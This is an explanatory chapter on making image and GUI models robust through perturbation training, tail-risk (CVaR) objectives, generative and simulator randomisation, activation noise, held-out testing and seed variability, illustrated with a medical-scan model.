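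## Training with random variation and retesting the model

A tester who finds random variation that makes a model fail can use the same variation to train a better one. For the scan-reading model, the company would make shifted and noisier copies of each training scan, keep the radiologist's label, and train the model on both the originals and the copies. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to 1992.

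### Average, tail and worst-case training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model considers the right answer improbable. With perturbations, each scan has many losses, one for each perturbation, so the developer has to decide how to combine them. Let $\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$ be the loss of model $f$ on scan $x$ with correct answer $y$ after perturbation $\delta$. The developer can minimise the average loss over random perturbations,

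$$\min_f\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[E_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big],$$

the average over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations,

$$\min_f\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{\rho}\big(\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big],$$

or the loss at the single worst perturbation in a permitted set $\Delta$,

$$\min_f\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

CVaR is the conditional value-at-risk used earlier to measure failures in the tail. The worst-case version is adversarial training.

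The choice matters because each objective can favour a different model. Suppose three models have these losses on 100 equally probable perturbations of one scan:

| | Loss on 90 perturbations | Loss on the next 9 | Loss on the last one | Average | Average of the worst 10% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | **0.31** | 2.20 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.39 | **1.22** | 5.0 |
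| Model C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | **1.5** |

Average training selects A, which is usually very accurate but does badly on a tenth of the perturbations. Worst-case training selects C, which avoids one very bad result but is less accurate everywhere else. Tail training selects B.

Robey and colleagues argue for the middle option because they think a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in worst-case training. In its simplest form, their method counts a training scan as a failure only if the model fails on more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbations. This count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise by small adjustments to the parameters. They therefore minimise the conditional value-at-risk, which can be written as

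$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\rho}(\ell) = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,E\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For model B and $\rho = 0.1$, the best threshold $\alpha$ is 0.8. Only the last perturbation exceeds it, by 4.2, so the result is $0.8 + 0.042/0.1 = 1.22$, as in the table. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw random perturbations of each scan and calculate the losses.
2. Adjust the scan's threshold $\alpha$ until about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it.
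3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the losses above the threshold.

Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives average training, and lowering it towards 0 brings the objective closer to the worst case. But a very small $\rho$ needs many draws, because with 20 draws per scan there is an 82% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1%.

### How much accuracy tail training costs

Robey and colleagues prove that ignoring even a tiny share $\rho$ of perturbations can remove almost all the extra error that comes from demanding robustness. Their proof covers two classes with normally distributed inputs and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each input. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, the extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but does not shrink when $\rho = 0$.

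This is because random noise in many dimensions moves an input very little in any particular direction. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the part of such a perturbation that points towards the boundary between two answers has a standard deviation of about $0.01\varepsilon$. An image only about $0.023\varepsilon$ from the boundary therefore keeps the same answer under 99% of perturbations, but it must be the full $\varepsilon$ away to keep it under all of them.

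This advantage depends on the kind of noise. When a patient lies further to the left, the image changes along essentially one direction. If that direction points straight at the boundary and the shift is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the image must be $0.98\varepsilon$ from the boundary to withstand 99% of shifts, almost the $\varepsilon$ needed to withstand all of them. The theorem is therefore encouraging for detector noise but not very informative about positioning.

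Robey and colleagues used uniform noise of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel in their experiments on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the share of all test images that the model classified correctly under at least 99 of 100 random perturbations.

| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Correct for at least 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
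| Random noise, average loss | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Best of five adversarial methods (DALE) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Tail training | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Tail training beat the best alternative by almost six percentage points while losing little ordinary accuracy. The gain was smaller on photographs of house numbers (1.8 points) and handwritten digits (0.2 points). Tail training gave no protection against attacks on CIFAR-10, so it would not help a company whose customers submit manipulated scans.

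*PRBench*, a later comparison, casts doubt on tail training's advantage over ordinary noise training. Multiplying each model's accuracy by its share of images with at most 1% failures gives about 89% for ordinary noise training and 83% for tail training, with noise of about the same size. The ranking differs from the earlier study's mainly because ordinary noise training did far better in *PRBench*. A developer should try ordinary noise training first, because it is simpler, and use tail training only if it does better on the developer's own data.

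### Learning natural variation from two sets of images

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) train a generator $G(x,\delta)$ to imitate variation that no simple formula describes, such as snow on a road sign. The generator takes an image $x$ and a short list of settings $\delta$, and outputs the same scene under different conditions. Changing $\delta$ might turn light snow into a blizzard.

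Their method works as follows:

1. Collect images under two conditions, such as road signs in clear weather and road signs in snow. The images need no labels, and the two sets need not show the same signs.
2. Train the generator so that its altered clear-weather images have the same distribution as the snowy ones. The network that they mostly use, called MUNIT, separates the content of an image from its conditions and then recombines the content with new conditions.
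3. Draw two to eight settings at random for each labelled training image, generate the altered image and keep the original label.
4. Train the classifier on the original and altered images.

In the last two steps, the developer can use all the random versions, keep only the highest-loss settings from several random draws, or follow the gradient of the loss to search for harmful settings. Robey and colleagues say random draws usually worked better than the gradient search, but their results are less clear. The gradient search was the most accurate in three of seven comparisons on road signs and house numbers.

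In one experiment, they trained generators on road signs with no disturbance and with disturbances of level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. They then tested the classifiers at level 5, which none of them had seen in training:

| Disturbance at level 5 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
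| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The comparison favoured the first two methods because they could use labelled images at level 2, while the generator used those images without labels. A generator can also be useful beyond the images it was trained on. One that learned brightness changes from German road signs raised accuracy on another collection of signs from 47.6% to 73.0%.

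Generators for two conditions can also be applied one after the other. On images with both fog and altered contrast, this raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%, although no training image had both. Despite this large improvement, the classifier still mislabeled more than three quarters of these images, which is too many for it to be useful in such conditions.

The results on ImageNet pictures are harder to interpret. Robey and colleagues trained generators on ten categories and classifiers on 50 others. Accuracy on artificially brightened pictures rose from 26.9% to 53.0%. A competing method, AugMix, scored 0.6%. Guessing among 50 categories would give about 2%, so AugMix was probably not working properly. In artificial fog, however, AugMix did better than the generator, with 29.1% compared with 24.6%.

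They also tested whether a better generator produces a more robust classifier. They saved a generator that changes image contrast at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps, and trained classifiers with each version. After 10 steps the generator produced only noise, and the classifier was about as accurate as one trained without a generator. Accuracy rose as the generated images became more realistic. With a trained generator, accuracy was 74%, compared with 56% for ordinary training. This supports the idea that realism matters, although the test covered only one kind of change in pictures of house numbers.

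Realistic images can still have the wrong labels. Suppose 2% of scans at the first hospital and 10% at a second show a tumour, and the company trains a generator to turn the first hospital's scans into scans like the second's. If the generator matches the second distribution perfectly, 10% of its output will show a tumour, so it must add tumours to at least 8% of the scans. Those scans would keep the label "no tumour". The company can reduce this risk by choosing scans with the same share of tumours from both hospitals, but it should also ask radiologists to check a sample of the output.

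### Drawing a simulator's settings at random

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to a simulator. The developer trains a model on simulated data, drawing the simulator's settings at random from ranges wide enough to include real-world conditions. Tobin and colleagues used it in 2017 to train a robot's vision system on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. If textures, lighting and colours vary throughout training, the model cannot rely on any particular combination of them, so it may process a real room as another variation.

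Training with random variation works only if realistic conditions fall within the ranges used and make up a reasonable share of the training data. Suppose a simulator of chest scans has three settings, for position, breathing and detector noise, and realistic values occupy a tenth of each range. If the settings are drawn uniformly and independently, only one simulated scan in 1,000 is realistic in all three. A model could fail on every realistic scan and still have an average error of 0.1% in the simulator.

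Measurements help the developer avoid ranges that are too narrow or too wide. The difference in lung height between two scans of a patient had a standard deviation of 2.8 mm. If the differences are normally distributed, a range of ±8 mm covers over 99% of them. With a range of ±30 mm, 73% of uniform draws would fall outside ±8 mm, so most of the training would prepare the model for changes that almost never happen. The developer can also draw directly from the measured distribution.

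Other settings, such as how strongly tissue scatters X-rays, may be impossible to measure in a patient. The developer can then adjust the ranges of these settings until simulated scans resemble real ones in noise, contrast and sharpness. Different settings may produce equally good matches, so the developer needs to check the result on real scans that were not used in the adjustment.

### A case where more variation did not help

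By 2026, researchers were also applying domain randomisation to software that operates a computer for its user. Such software needs a model that can search a screenshot for the button or field named in an instruction. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages as a simulator. It displayed each page again with a different visual style, smaller text or a zoom of 70%. It also replaced direct instructions, such as "click the 'Submit' button", with relational ones, which describe the target's position relative to another element.

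The tests used three 7-billion-parameter models and 390 steps from recorded web tasks. Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Relational instructions lowered it much more, with UI-TARS-1.5 falling from 91% to 35%. Changing the style altered whether 15% of predictions were correct, but average accuracy changed little because 378 became wrong and 320 became right.

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve UI-TARS-1.5 by training it further on randomly altered pages. They used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, here 0.042% of the total. None of the mixtures of altered pages improved accuracy on average. With 6,500 examples, the mixture of zoomed pages and smaller text did the most harm, lowering accuracy by about 3.3 points on direct instructions when the model answered without reasoning first.

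Training on more data lowered accuracy further. After training on about 25,000 examples, the model's accuracy on direct instructions for zoomed pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, even though the training data included zoomed pages. Training on 25,000 examples from five existing datasets of real screens also lowered accuracy. The real data lowered it by similar amounts across the kinds of change, while the altered pages lowered it more on the changes that the model had seen in training.

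Wang and colleagues conclude that the training method was probably the main problem, because both kinds of data did harm. This is plausible, but they did not compare any altered-page mixture with one made only of unaltered pages from the same archive, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the variation and how much any further training of this kind would have caused. They also tested only one model and one small LoRA setting. A larger update, or training the model with variation from the start, might have worked.

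The study is still a useful warning, because adding realistic variation to the training data seems so clearly helpful that a developer might skip the retest. Sadrieh found that different wordings of one example can pull a model's parameters in opposite directions, which suggests one way such training can go wrong.

### Adding noise inside the network

Developers can also add random variation to a neural network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such noise works better if it follows the pattern of a real disturbance.

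They first trained a small network on pictures of clothing. They then compared the activations $x_L$ at layer $L$ for each original picture with the activations $x'_L$ for a modified version, and calculated the covariance matrix

$$C = Cov(x'_L - x_L).$$

This matrix shows which activations the modification changes most and which ones change together. They added normally distributed noise with this covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on unmodified pictures. For comparison, they also used noise that kept the individual variances but not the correlations, and independent noise of equal variance in each activation. All three kinds of noise had the same total variance. The table shows accuracy on modified pictures, averaged over ten networks.

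| Modification | Correlated noise | Separate variances only | Equal, independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Random black square | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Pixel noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

For rotation, blur and obstruction, the correlations accounted for nearly all of the gain. This fits the earlier point that independent noise poorly imitates a change that affects many measurements together.

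But noise based on one natural modification gave little or no protection against most others, apart from some transfer between kinds of pixel noise and between snow and brightness. A developer using this method therefore has to know which modification to expect. Stronger noise also reduced accuracy on unmodified pictures.

A developer with that knowledge could also train directly on rotated or blurred pictures. Preble and colleagues did not test this alternative for natural modifications, so their results do not show that noise inside the network is the better choice. Against one type of attack, ordinary adversarial training was more accurate, at 74% compared with 57% for their method. They present the method as a proof of concept, motivated partly by the variability of nerve cells in the brain.

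### Keeping some variation and some hospitals for the retest

After training with random variation, a model will usually do better when tested on the same variation. To find out whether the model has become more robust in general, the company needs to keep some kinds of variation out of training. If it can simulate ten causes of variation, for example, it could train on seven and test on the other three. Those three should affect the image in different ways from the seven, because a model trained on one kind of blur may well handle another kind but do no better on images of a tilted patient.

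The company should also keep some hospitals out of training. With five hospitals, it can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until it has tested on each hospital once. Doing this with and without the random variation shows how much the variation helps at new hospitals. Suppose the variation lowers the error rate on perturbed scans from 8% to 4%, but lowers the average error rate at the omitted hospitals only from 12.0% to 11.8%. The model has then learned to handle the simulated variation, but this has hardly helped at new hospitals.

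This procedure produces five models, each trained on scans from four hospitals. If the company then trains a final model on all five hospitals, it needs a sixth to test that model independently. It also needs a new hospital if developers change the training in response to results from an omitted hospital. They have then fitted the method to that hospital, even though the model tested on its scans was not trained on them.

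The retest should also include ordinary scans. Variation in training can lower accuracy on undisturbed data, as it did in the experiments with noise inside the network, so the old model may be better for most patients. If the new model misses an extra 2% of the tumours in ordinary scans but finds an extra 10% of those in disturbed scans, it finds more tumours overall only if disturbed scans contain more than a sixth of all tumours.

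### Why each retrained model needs its own test

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why it is unsafe to test a training procedure once and then trust every model it produces. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, even when the training data and the model's design stay the same. Which model the developer gets can depend on the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In a neural network, the seed typically determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

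D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that did not affect performance on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests to examine behaviour that those data do not reveal. Some tests compared groups within the data, some used a shifted distribution, and others changed individual inputs. In every application, the models differed from one another on the stress tests.

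Training several versions of a model also helps to find the cause of a failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any version with the best possible ordinary score would use them. If every version fails a stress test in the same way, the developer should look for a similarly misleading feature in the data. If some versions pass and others fail, the training data are compatible with both behaviours. The developer can select versions by their stress test results or add training examples that distinguish between the two behaviours.

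A paired comparison can show whether chance is a likely explanation for a difference between two versions of a model. Suppose both versions are 90% accurate on ordinary scans, but on 400 scans from portable machines, the first is wrong on 48 and the second on 72. Both are wrong on 36 of the same scans, so the comparison depends on the 48 scans that only one version gets wrong, 12 for the first and 36 for the second. If the versions were equally good, the difference between these two counts would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$. The observed difference of 24 is about 3.5 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

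Even ordinary scores vary more than a few training runs can show. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with image classifiers and forecasting models, training each model with 100 different seeds, while most studies use three to ten. Training produced nearly three times as many unusually bad versions of the forecasting models as of the image classifiers. A good average score did not predict consistency across seeds among image classifiers, and only moderately predicted it among forecasting models.

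Coakley and Gundersen also analysed the shape of 122 score distributions. Of the 39 that differed substantially from a normal distribution, 37 came from forecasting models. For those models, an average and a standard deviation can misrepresent the risk of a bad version. They measured only ordinary performance, so their results do not show how much the same models would have differed under stress.

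Suppose a training method produces an unusually bad version in 5% of runs. Five runs have only a 23% chance of including one, and raising this chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Few companies can train a large model 59 times, but they can test the one version they intend to release, which is much easier than describing every version the method could produce.

If the company trains ten versions and picks the one with the fewest errors in the stress test, it should test that version again on new scans, because luck influenced the choice. It should also repeat the stress tests whenever it retrains the model, even if only the seed has changed and the ordinary score is the same.
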